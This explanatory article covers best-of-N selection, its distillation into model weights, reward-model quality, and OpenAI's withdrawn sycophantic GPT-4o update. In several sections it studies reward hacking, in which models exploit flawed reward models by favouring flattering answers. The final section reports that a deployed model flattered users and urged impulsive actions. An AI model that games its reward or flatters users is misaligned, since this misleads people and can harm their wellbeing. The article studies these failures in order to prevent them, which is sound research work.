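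The method has done badly in smaller experiments. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the best of eight answers and saw only a marginal improvement over the starting model. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on the best movie review from pools of 10 to 600 and found that the models moved too far from the starting model for the reward they gained.

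Part of the problem is that the method wastes every answer except the winner. The loss also does little to discourage bad answers. Fine-tuning on selected answers minimizes the forward KL divergence, which averages over the answers that selection delivers and so mainly penalizes a model for missing them. A model that matched the target 90% of the time and wrote nonsense the other 10% would have a forward divergence of only 0.105 nats. The backward KL divergence averages over the model's own answers and would penalize the nonsense heavily, but it does little to penalize a model for missing answers. If the target divides its probability equally between two kinds of answer, a model that gives only one of them has a backward divergence of just 0.69 nats, while its forward divergence is infinite.

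### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

Gui and colleagues' remedy, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring answer in each pool. They proved that if a model samples exactly from the best-of-n distribution (*n* is their symbol for N), then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi_n(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_n(y_{\text{worst}})} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_{\text{worst}})}\right] = (n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

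The right-hand side is 1 for *n* = 2 and 18.15 for *n* = 8. Training measures how much the model has widened the log-probability gap between the best and worst answers in each pair, then penalizes the squared difference from this number. The formula sets the penalty strength, so the developer doesn't have to tune it.

This loss constrains only the gap, so training can satisfy it while making the best answer less likely. For example, if training lowers the log-probability of the best answer by 2 and that of the worst by 20.15, the gap widens by the required 18.15, but the best answer is only 14% as likely as before. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. BoNBoN therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer, weighted so that the two terms contribute about equally.

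They describe the best-of-n distribution as the minimizer of both terms, but it doesn't exactly minimize the squared one. Best-of-n satisfies the formula on average, but the gap varies from pair to pair, and the loss penalizes each deviation. For *n* = 2 and unlimited data, the exact minimizer of the squared term makes each answer's probability proportional to its starting probability times *e*<sup>2U</sup>, where *U* is its score quantile. That distribution has a win rate of 65.7%, close to the 66.7% for best-of-2.

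The experiments used Pythia-2.8B on two tasks, single-turn dialogue and summaries of Reddit posts. A public reward model replaced the human labels in the training data and also scored the results. On dialogue, a BoNBoN model trained with *n* = 8 beat the starting model about 85% of the time. Best-of-8 selection should win 8/9 of the time, or 88.9%. An unchanged model would win 50% of the time, so a single answer from the BoNBoN model kept about 90% of selection's gain over that baseline.

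Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with direct preference optimization (DPO) and with IPO, a variant that aims for a fixed log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected answers. They ran DPO and IPO on the datasets' original answer pairs and, separately, on the best and worst of eight answers from the starting model. Both methods worked substantially better on the starting model's answers, which supports training on the model's own answers. BoNBoN still achieved a higher win rate for a given change in length than DPO or IPO.

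The DPO and IPO models that matched BoNBoN's win rate wrote answers nearly twice as long as the starting model's, while best-of-8 and BoNBoN changed length only slightly. The same reward model had labelled the data for every method, so its length bias can't by itself explain the difference. If the methods had only reweighted answers by score, similar gains in reward should have brought similar gains in length, as in the calculation in the previous section. The extra words must have come largely from the training losses. Models with similar estimated KL divergence also differed widely in length, so a developer who monitored only divergence could have missed a change that any reader would notice.

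### Variational best-of-N: imitation as RLHF with a different reward

Amini and colleagues minimize the backward divergence instead, using PPO. Their method, variational best-of-N or vBoN, has a simplified form that maximizes

$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log U(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

This is the RLHF objective with the logarithm of the score's quantile as the reward and 1/(N − 1) as the penalty weight. An answer at the first percentile receives a reward of −4.6, a median answer −0.69, and one at the 90th percentile −0.11. The maximum is 0. The reward therefore discourages bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones, and an answer with a greatly inflated score receives no more reward than any other top-scoring answer.

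The quantile has to be estimated from samples. Before training, the team drew answers to each prompt from the starting model and scored them. They later recorded the fraction of these scores that each new answer beat. Estimates from 250 samples were statistically indistinguishable from estimates from 600 on all 5,000 movie-review prompts. Even 32 samples, which took ten minutes to process on one GPU, gave competitive results for N = 10. Once these scores exist, raising N requires no further samples.

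However, small errors in the quantile matter more when N is large. With 200 samples, an answer that beats them all gets the top quantile whether its true percentile is 99.5 or 99.99. This error is tolerable at N = 100, where an answer at the 99.99th percentile should gain 1.6 times as much probability as one at the 99.5th. At N = 1,000 it should gain 135 times as much, and 200 samples are too few to distinguish the two.

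In the first test, the team trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive movie reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the reward model. They then identified the trained models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence. vBoN produced 50% of these, PPO with the raw score 33%, DPO 10% and BoNBoN 7%. When the team used win rate instead of average reward, vBoN's share was again 50%, but DPO's rose to 42% and PPO's fell to 4%. Best-of-N selection did better than all of these methods.

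The summarization test used a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model for training and selection, and a separate 6.9-billion-parameter one for judging. With N = 100, selection had the highest win rates and scores at all four sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make word choices more random). Among the trained models, vBoN came closest. It clearly beat ordinary PPO at the two lower temperatures and roughly matched it at the two higher ones. For one post about a couple stuck in a rut, the judge gave the starting model's summary 3.08, PPO's 4.59, vBoN's 6.79 and the selected one 9.18. A single post is weak evidence, but this order matches the averages at that temperature.

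The comparison with PPO nearly isolates the effect of the target distribution, because the two runs shared an algorithm, a starting model and a reward model and differed in how they used the score. However, their penalties may not have been equally strong. Amini and colleagues set PPO's β to 0.05 and treated this as equivalent to N = 100, whereas 1/(N − 1) would be about 0.01. Because raw scores and log quantiles have different scales, neither value guarantees equal optimization pressure. The gap between vBoN and selection at inference is easier to interpret. With the same reward model and the same N, the vBoN-trained model gave worse answers than selection did, so distillation lost part of the gain on this task.

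### BOND: many rounds of best-of-2

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combined the two divergences. Their objective is the Jeffreys divergence, a weighted average

$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_N)$$

The forward term fine-tunes the model on selected answers, and the backward term is the RL step with log quantiles as rewards. The experiment trained a T5 model to summarize news articles, with best-of-8 as the target. Weighting the two terms equally reduced both divergences, whereas training on either term alone left the other divergence higher. The equal mixture also raised score quantiles about as much as the backward term alone did. The forward term alone raised them less, which agrees with the weak results from plain fine-tuning on selected answers.

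To avoid drawing large pools, Sessa and colleagues use the fact that the best of two answers, each already the best of two, is the best of four. They train the model to imitate best-of-2 from a reference copy of itself, called the anchor, then move the anchor to the improved model and repeat. In the practical version, J-BOND, each prompt takes one answer from the model and two from the anchor:

1. Fine-tune the model on the better of the two anchor answers.
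2. Give the model's own answer a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −0.69, the same as its log quantile.
3. Move the anchor's weights a small step towards the model's.

On Google's Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved more reward at a given divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm than PPO, did at any of four penalty strengths. J-BOND's reward keeps rising as training continues, so the developer doesn't have to choose N, which Sessa and colleagues consider an advantage. They also used J-BOND to train the released Gemma 1.1 models.

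With a flawed reward model, the missing limit is a risk. If each round imitated best-of-2 perfectly, the three-answer example would develop as follows.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent N | Flattering answers | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.0% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 2 | 9.8% | 0.72 |
| 2 | 4 | 18.5% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 8 | 33.7% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 16 | 56.0% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 32 | 80.6% | 0.19 |
| 6 | 64 | 96.2% | 0.04 |

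Twenty rounds of distillation would correspond to selecting from about a million candidates, which is too many to sample for each response at inference. That limit accidentally protects against over-optimizing the reward model. Repeated distillation removes it, so the developer has to decide when to stop by checking quality with something other than the reward model.

### What the weights cannot keep

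If the model imitated the selected answers perfectly on every prompt, users would receive the same mix of answers as under selection, so the answers would be just as good on average without a reward model at inference. Answers get worse when imitation is imperfect, especially on unfamiliar prompts, and there is no longer a reward model to check them.

Recognizing a good answer can also be easier than writing one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts and a scorer can reliably identify a correct solution. Best-of-16 then returns a correct answer 97% of the time. To match this, a distilled model would have to solve the problem 97% of the time in a single attempt, with a sixteenth of the computation. This difficulty seldom arises with summaries and movie reviews, so the results above may overstate how well distillation would work for mathematics or programming.

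In the summarization test, the models were trained only on posts from two Reddit forums about relationships, but they did about as well on posts from other forums. This is some evidence that they generalize, though it is a weak test of unfamiliar prompts because writing a summary is much the same task in any forum.

Distillation also builds N into the model's weights. The developer can still select among the distilled model's answers, and the best of 4 answers from a perfect imitation of best-of-8 would be equivalent to best-of-32. Going back to N = 1, however, requires the old weights or retraining. As after RLHF, changing the reward model also requires another training run, which Ichihara and colleagues describe as the most resource-intensive part of the process, and the system has no score it could use to decline a question.

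Finally, selecting the best of N answers can make no answer more than N times as likely as before. The distribution that a distilled model is trained to match obeys this limit, but the model itself can exceed it. The long answers that Gui and colleagues saw when they trained on the gap alone are an example, because the loss they used was meant to reproduce best-of-n.

### Are the reward model's errors distilled too?

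In theory, a model trained to imitate the selected answers also learns the mistakes of the selection process, because a perfect copy would make them as often as selection does. An imperfect copy might pick up fewer of these mistakes if it learned less from the selected answers overall, or it might add mistakes of its own.

The experiments provide little evidence of whether training improved the answers or only raised their scores. Gui and colleagues evaluated their models with the same reward model that had labelled the training data, so any answer it overrated counted as a success. When asked whether the world is flat or round, their starting model answered that it is "most commonly viewed as flat". The BoNBoN model answered that it is "flat to a great extent" and added that scientists no longer accept this. The second answer is still wrong, though it may well have scored higher than the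 first.

Amini and colleagues' separate judge is a better check. Selection from 100 summaries and its distilled version both scored well with it, so neither had merely exploited quirks of the smaller reward model. The judge and the smaller reward model both belong to the Pythia family, though, and may share errors. The team also tested only one value of N on this task, so the results can't show whether true quality peaks at the same N before and after distillation. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their log-quantile reward is more robust to reward hacking than the raw score, because it ignores the size of scores and mainly discourages bad answers. Like other rank-based rewards, it can still be high for a bad answer that the reward model ranks first.

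To test this directly, researchers could use the proxy-gold design. They would select answers with a small proxy at many values of N and train a model to imitate the answers selected at each N. The gold model would then score both the selected answers and the trained model's answers. If gold reward started to fall at the same N for both, that would show that the trained model had learned the proxy's errors along with the benefits of selection.

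### Training a model that selection will use later

Ordinary RL improves a model's average answer. If the developer plans to keep selecting answers at inference, though, the user will receive the best of several, and improving the average can make that best answer worse.

Suppose a model can approach a programming task in two ways. The safe approach always passes 60% of the tests. The risky one passes all of them 30% of the time and none otherwise. The safe approach has the higher average score, 0.6 against 0.3, so RL on the average score would teach the model to use it every time. But with four attempts and a selector that runs the tests, the selected answer would average 0.6 with the safe approach and 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76 with the risky one, so this training would make the selected answer worse. With only two attempts, the risky approach would average 0.51 and the safe one would still be better.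 The right training therefore depends on how many candidates the system will draw.

*InfAlign* (2024) handles this by changing the reward before RLHF. The method first calibrates each score by converting it to a quantile among the starting model's answers to the same prompt. It then applies a function suited to the procedure the system will use at inference. For an important class of procedures, this function depends only on the procedure, so the developer can keep it when the reward model or the starting model changes. If the system will generate only one answer, the calibrated score needs no further change. For best-of-N, it makes sense to use a function that is steep near the top of the range, because the selector will discard most mediocre answers. *InfAlign* also reports that calibration helped reduce reward hacking.

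Bagirov and colleagues optimize the selected answer directly. Their objective, max@k, is the average of the highest reward among *k* attempts. They sample *n* solutions to a problem, consider every possible group of *k*, and credit each solution with the top rewards of the groups that contain it. If the solutions are sorted from the lowest reward to the highest, the credit for solution *i* is

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{1}{\binom{n}{k}}\left[\binom{i-1}{k-1} r_i + \sum_{j>i}\binom{j-2}{k-2} r_j\right]$$

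where a binomial coefficient counts as zero if its top number is smaller than its bottom one.

If four solutions have rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and *k* is 2, their credits are 0.28, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.50. Ordinary GRPO would make the third solution more likely, because its reward is above the average of 0.425. Under max@2, its credit is slightly below the average of 0.35, so training makes it slightly less likely and concentrates on the best solution. The two weakest solutions get equal credit because a pair's highest reward comes from one of them only when they are paired with each other.

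Bagirov and colleagues credit this estimator to Walder and Karkhanis. They extend it to training that reuses solutions from a slightly older version of the model, as PPO and GRPO usually do. Correcting exactly for the difference between the two versions would require going through every group, so they use an approximation that holds while the versions remain close.

In these experiments a program ran the tests, so the top reward usually went to a solution that deserved it. A learned reward model can give the top reward to a solution that doesn't. If half the risky solutions with a score of 1 were worthless, the best of four would be worth 0.38 on average instead of 0.76, and the safe approach would have been better. If the operator later switched selection off to save computation, users would receive single risky attempts, worth 0.3 on average with accurate scores and 0.15 with these errors.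 A model trained for selection therefore needs a scorer that is available when the user asks and is right about the highest-scoring answers.

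## Which reward models suit selection and which suit training

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model ranking every pair of answers correctly is the best possible one for best-of-N selection, but that training with it can be slow.

A reward model is ideal for selection if it ranks answers exactly as the true standard does, because its highest-scoring candidate in any pool is then also the best one. The gaps between scores don't affect which answer is selected, but they matter in training because the size of each update depends on them.

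### Why nearly equal scores slow training down

Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Reward variance measures how widely it spreads the scores of the answers that a particular language model tends to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{start}}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r)^2\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Here *y* and *y′* are two independent answers from the starting model, and *r̄* is the average score of that model's answers. Moving the scores closer together without changing their order lowers their variance but does not change accuracy.

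The effect on training is easiest to see in a model that has one adjustable number for each answer and gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its number. One step of policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO, changes an answer's number by

$$\eta\,\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big)$$

where η is the step size. If all the likely answers score close to the average, every change is tiny.

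In the earlier three-answer example, the plain answer has a true quality of 0.5, the helpful one 1 and the flattering one 0. This version adds gibberish, which is worse than all three and which the starting model almost never produces. Two reward models score answers from 0 to 1. The exact one ranks everything correctly but uses most of its scale to separate gibberish from the rest. The rough one ranks the three common answers as the flawed reward model did in earlier sections.

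| | Exact reward model | Rough reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores: plain, helpful, flattering | 0.95, 1.00, 0.90 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| Random pairs misranked | almost none | 9.5% |
| Reward variance | 0.0008 | 0.087 |
| True quality with best-of-4 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| True quality with best-of-16 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| True quality after one training step (η = 1) | 0.652 | 0.673 |

The starting model's average quality is 0.650, so the first training step improves quality about ten times as much with the rough reward model as with the exact one, even though the rough model is far worse for selection. This temporary lead comes from quickly moving probability from plain answers to helpful ones. With exact updates and no KL penalty, a long enough run would end with only flattering answers under the rough model and only helpful ones under the exact model.

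Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the average true reward by a given amount. The bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the bound by ten. It applies to ordinary language models but assumes exact gradients and very small steps. They also proved, for the simplified kind of model above, that at almost any level of accuracy some reward models make training fast and others make it arbitrarily slow.

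Multiplying every score by ten raises the variance a hundredfold, but it isn't an easy fix for low variance, because a real training run estimates each update from a few sampled answers and the multiplication also amplifies the noise in those estimates. In preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the trends, and the team put all its reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

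### The experiments on reward variance

The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B as the starting model and a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. The team trained five reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had compared. For some prompts, both answers came from the starting model, and for the rest they came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The five models differed in how many prompts were of each kind. A sixth reward model ranked answers as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the five trained models, the sixth model and ArmoRM.

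| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting model's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the starting model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (ground truth) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

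Training with the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, a learned proxy even worked better than ArmoRM's scores, although those scores defined the true reward. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell. Training with more accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting model.

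After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy alone had a negative correlation, partly because the team built the squeezed model to be accurate and slow. Each correlation is based on only a handful of reward models, and Razin and colleagues say the relation can differ with another set.

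Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the model being trained, so a reward model can suit one starting model and not another. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. It can train a model that already gives that answer fairly often, but if a model almost never gives that answer, all its likely answers get the same score. In a second experiment, the team trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, and which one led to the highest true reward depended on the starting model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance every time and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match.

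None of these experiments used best-of-N, so the contrast with selection rests on the proof. The proof covers only a perfect ranking, so it doesn't guarantee that a reward model with 80% accuracy selects better than one with 75%.

### How well a benchmark predicts each use

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on imperfect reward models. The benchmark's 1,865 prompts test factuality, mathematics, safety and other skills. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

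To test selection, the team generated 16 answers per prompt with a version of Tülu 3 8B whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest, on seven tasks including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results across the tasks. The reward models ranged from very weak to very strong, so the high correlation is less useful for choosing between two good ones.

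The team used PPO to train the same starting model with each of 17 reward models. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained by direct preference optimization averaged 60.3. Low benchmark scores roughly identified the weakest reward models. But when the reward model suited the starting model, reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about the same average, close to 60.3.

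Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly in PPO because they were built from a different language model than the one being trained. Those built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 72.8 on the benchmark, against 68.2 for those built from the Tülu model that PPO was training. Yet the Llama-based ones often failed to improve the Tülu model at all, even though Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share the same pretrained base and differ only in their later training. A weaker KL penalty did not remove the problem. Results also dropped, though less, when a reward model had learned from prompts unlike those in the PPO run.

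Malik and colleagues did not establish why the mismatch matters. One possible reason is that the reward model's scores for the Tülu model's answers vary little. Another is that training moves the model towards answers the reward model scores unreliably, whereas the 16 candidates in the selection test all came from the unchanged model. They advise applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Switching to another benchmark would help little, because the other benchmarks also predicted results well for selection and poorly for PPO. Across the 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with four other tests.

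An earlier comparison, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), even found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench led to worse results after RLHF. A benchmark like this could still help identify bad reward models, even if it fails to rank the good ones correctly.

### The same reward models in both uses

The same change can improve a reward model for both training and selection. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) changed how a reward model learns, and the new version beat the baseline both as a reward for RLHF and at selecting answers.

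The two uses came apart in a test by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They studied comparisons on which annotators disagree. If three of five people prefer an answer, a developer can record a plain win or a soft label of 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the soft label asks for a lead of 0.41 points, while the plain win rewards an ever larger lead. The team trained one reward model on each kind of label. A third, the Gaussian model, predicted a mean score and a variance for every answer. (That variance stands for disagreement about a single answer, and is not the reward variance described above.)

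One proposed method adds two rough labels to each answer, one for whether its quality passes a low threshold and one for whether it passes a high threshold. Comparisons alone can't determine the Gaussian model's scale, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

The team then used all the reward models both to select answers and as rewards for PPO, starting from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. A 13-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge on 500 new prompts. In selection, the soft-label, plain-win and Gaussian models performed about equally. In PPO, the judge's scores fell quickly with the plain-win and Gaussian models, which the team attributes to reward hacking, but not with the soft-label model. The version with the two extra labels did best in selection and stayed stable in PPO.

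A developer who chose among the first three models by their RewardBench accuracy would have picked the wrong one, the plain-win model, which scored 75.9% against 73.2% for the Gaussian model and 71.7% for the soft-label model. On another benchmark, built from human preferences, the soft-label model scored highest, at 59.3%.

These results seem to contradict RewardBench 2, where reward models differed clearly in selection but hardly at all in PPO. Part of the explanation may be how each team reported PPO. Malik and colleagues reported the best saved version from each run, so a model that peaked and then collapsed would look as good as one that stayed at its peak. Fang and colleagues tracked the judge's score throughout the run. Both results could therefore be true if reward models lead to similar peaks but differ in how long training can safely continue. The evidence for that difference is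 weaker, because Fang and colleagues' PPO comparison used reward models from a single dataset and one learned judge.

### The answers that average accuracy misses

The rough reward model in the example ranks more than 90% of random pairs correctly and still ruins best-of-16. Its errors all involve the flattering answers, which sit at the very top of its ranking. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, proposed a statistic that looks only there. (This is a different group from the one behind BoNBoN.)

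Let *Q*(*u*) be the average true quality of answers whose score is at quantile *u* among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, and let μ be the average quality of all its answers. The tail excess is

$$\mathcal{T}_\tau = \frac{1}{1-\tau}\int_\tau^1 \big(Q(u) - \mu\big)\,du$$

With τ at 0.95, this is the average quality of the top-scoring 5% of answers minus the average quality of all answers. For the rough reward model it is 0 − 0.65 = −0.65, so a random answer would be better on average than one from the top 5%. The difference is −0.05 for the top 12.5% and +0.10 for the top 20%. Because the result depends on the share of top-scoring answers included, that share has to suit the planned N. At N = 64, nearly half of the delivered answers come from the top 1%.

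An additional candidate changes the delivered answer only if it outscores the best one so far. Gui, Shao and colleagues use this to show that going from N to N + 1 candidates changes average quality by

$$V_{N+1} - V_N = \int_0^1 u^N (1-u)\, dQ(u)$$

The weight *u*<sup>N</sup>(1 − *u*) is the probability that the first N candidates all fall below quantile *u* and the next one lands above it. It peaks at *u* = N/(N + 1), so each increase in N tests a slightly higher part of the ranking. The paper also proves that the curve of quality against N can't change direction more often than *Q* does. If quality always rises with score, the curve never falls as N increases.

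A test that samples few answers per prompt can miss a reward model's errors if they occur only among the highest scores. If answers are either right or wrong, an error confined to the top 0.1% of scores can shift accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points when the reward model selects from 16 answers (N = 16), but by up to 63 points when N = 1,000. A test with 32 answers per prompt therefore can't rule out a decline at N = 100.

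The theory also covers Laplace errors, whose probability falls exponentially with their size. With these errors, answer quality plateaus. Even normally distributed errors can push quality below that of a random answer if bad answers have the largest errors. In one simulation of this kind, quality fell even though the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

### Tests of tail calibration

For real answers, the team used public pools of 32 responses per prompt, released with *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The pools cover five tasks with checkable answers, and testing 13 reward models on each task gave 65 combinations. The tail excess for the top four responses was negative in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. Eurus-RM-7B did best when choosing between two responses (N = 2) and had lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Three other models, including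 the very large Nemotron-340B, made answers worse starting at N = 2, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

Input format can affect how well a reward model selects answers. In a controlled test on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems. When a Tülu 3 reward model was given both question and answer, accuracy showed no statistically supported decline as the number of answers it chose from (N) grew. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and fell by 6.0 points at N = 256, and the tail excess for the top 1% turned negative. Masking the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline, so the missing question was not the whole cause and the changed format probably contributed.

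To test whether the tail excess can predict when limiting N will help, the team split each combination's prompts in half. They calculated the tail excess on one half and, if it was negative, used that half to choose a limit on N. They then checked the results on the other half. Limiting N clearly helped in nine of the 130 trials. Given one trial where it helped and one where it didn't, the tail excess correctly picked out the first 98.3% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, did worse than guessing.

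That weakens the paper's case against average accuracy, as the team acknowledges. In practice, reward models that were unreliable on the answers they scored highest also tended to rank answers poorly overall. But ranking accuracy was measured on the same task and the same kind of answers, so a developer can't assume that a general benchmark score would work as well. The tail excess also indicates which values of N are at risk. Acting on it raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points in the six bad combinations, about the same as a soft selection rule applied throughout.

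The statistic is less suited to training. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for ArmoRM and its squeezed copy, which trained at very different speeds.

### What to measure before each use

The most useful test of a reward model for selection is the kind of calibration that HedgeTune uses to choose N, run on requests like those the developer receives. Each prompt needs a pool of at least as many answers as the largest N under consideration, and the same pool gives the result for every smaller N. With 32 answers and N = 4, for example, the top-ranked answer has a weight of 4/32 in the average, because a random four would include it that often. If labels are scarce, they should go to the highest-scoring answers and to a random sample used to estimate the average.

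Comparisons have to be between answers to the same prompt. A judge that gave 9 to every answer on easy questions and 3 to every answer on hard ones would agree well with true quality overall, but it could not choose between two answers to the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) identifies this weakness in fixed judges that select answers. The paper predicts that it would also affect training, since learning depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, but it includes no training experiments.

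Before training, a developer should put the candidate reward models' scores on a common scale, then measure each one's accuracy and reward variance on the starting model's own answers to the training prompts. A reward model built from the same language model as the one being trained is the safer choice. These checks can eliminate poor options, but they describe only the start of the run, because the model's answers change during training. A short trial run with each remaining reward model, evaluated independently of that reward model and continued past the peak in quality, would also show how quickly quality falls.

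The studies differ on how far apart scores should be. Razin and colleagues suggest that training reward models to separate answers by larger margins might speed up RLHF. In the tests by Fang and colleagues, plain wins produced larger margins than soft labels, and the reward model with the larger margins was the one that failed in PPO. Large margins may help early progress and make later reward hacking worse, as in the three-answer example, but neither team tested this. Testing it would require measuring the reward variance of both kinds of model and tracking the true reward throughout each run.

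## What deployed systems show

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within a week because it flattered users. OpenAI's two accounts of the episode describe in unusual detail how reward signals in training can go wrong in a product.

### The GPT-4o update

According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains ChatGPT updates with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the system used memory and added fresher data.

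Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI initially believed that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' votes had probably amplified the shift, because user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a new signal can do this while the old one stays the same. Suppose half the starting model's answers agree with a false belief and half correct it. The primary signal gives corrections 2 points and agreement 1, while the votes give corrections 0 and agreement 3. If training uses only the primary signal, 27% of answers in the tilted distribution with β = 1 agree with the false belief. If training adds the votes at half weight, agreement scores 2.5 and correction scores 2, so 62% of answers agree.

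OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and it acknowledges risks to mental health. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Not every answer was sycophantic, but every request to the updated model went through the same altered weights. ChatGPT's memory, which is separate from the weights, may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

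The votes have received most of the blame for the sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the withdrawal, says that OpenAI attributed the problem to overtraining on them. OpenAI's longer account lists the votes as one of several changes that may have contributed. It includes no results from retraining the model without them, so their share of the effect remains unknown. The votes may have measured quite accurately what users liked at that moment, in which case predicting them better wouldn't have fixed the problem.

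### Why the checks missed it

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, checked for safety problems, and gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in real use. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The safety checks that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

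None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the numbers were favourable, and OpenAI launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. If users favoured flattering answers when their votes were used for training, they would favour them in the test too. In the terms of the proxy-gold experiments, OpenAI was partly checking the proxy reward against itself. The expert testers were a more independent check, but they produced no score to compare with the other results.

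### Patch and rollback

OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. OpenAI says this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

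The patch shows that a developer can partly counteract a behaviour learned in training without changing the weights. However, the learned tendency remained, and OpenAI went on to replace the whole model. OpenAI could do this quickly because the older weights still existed and behaved acceptably, so it didn't have to find the cause or train anything before users got better answers.

Rolling back an update also removes its improvements. To keep them without the sycophancy, OpenAI would have had to train and test a new version with different reward signals. The company promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to treat personality and reliability problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early testing phase that users could opt into.

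### How reward models chose Llama's training data

Meta has published much more about its training methods than OpenAI did in its two posts. *Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The team trained them on public data and more than a million comparisons by Meta's annotators. It started both from versions of the chat model, because a reward model that lacked some of the chat model's knowledge might have favoured fabrications it couldn't detect.

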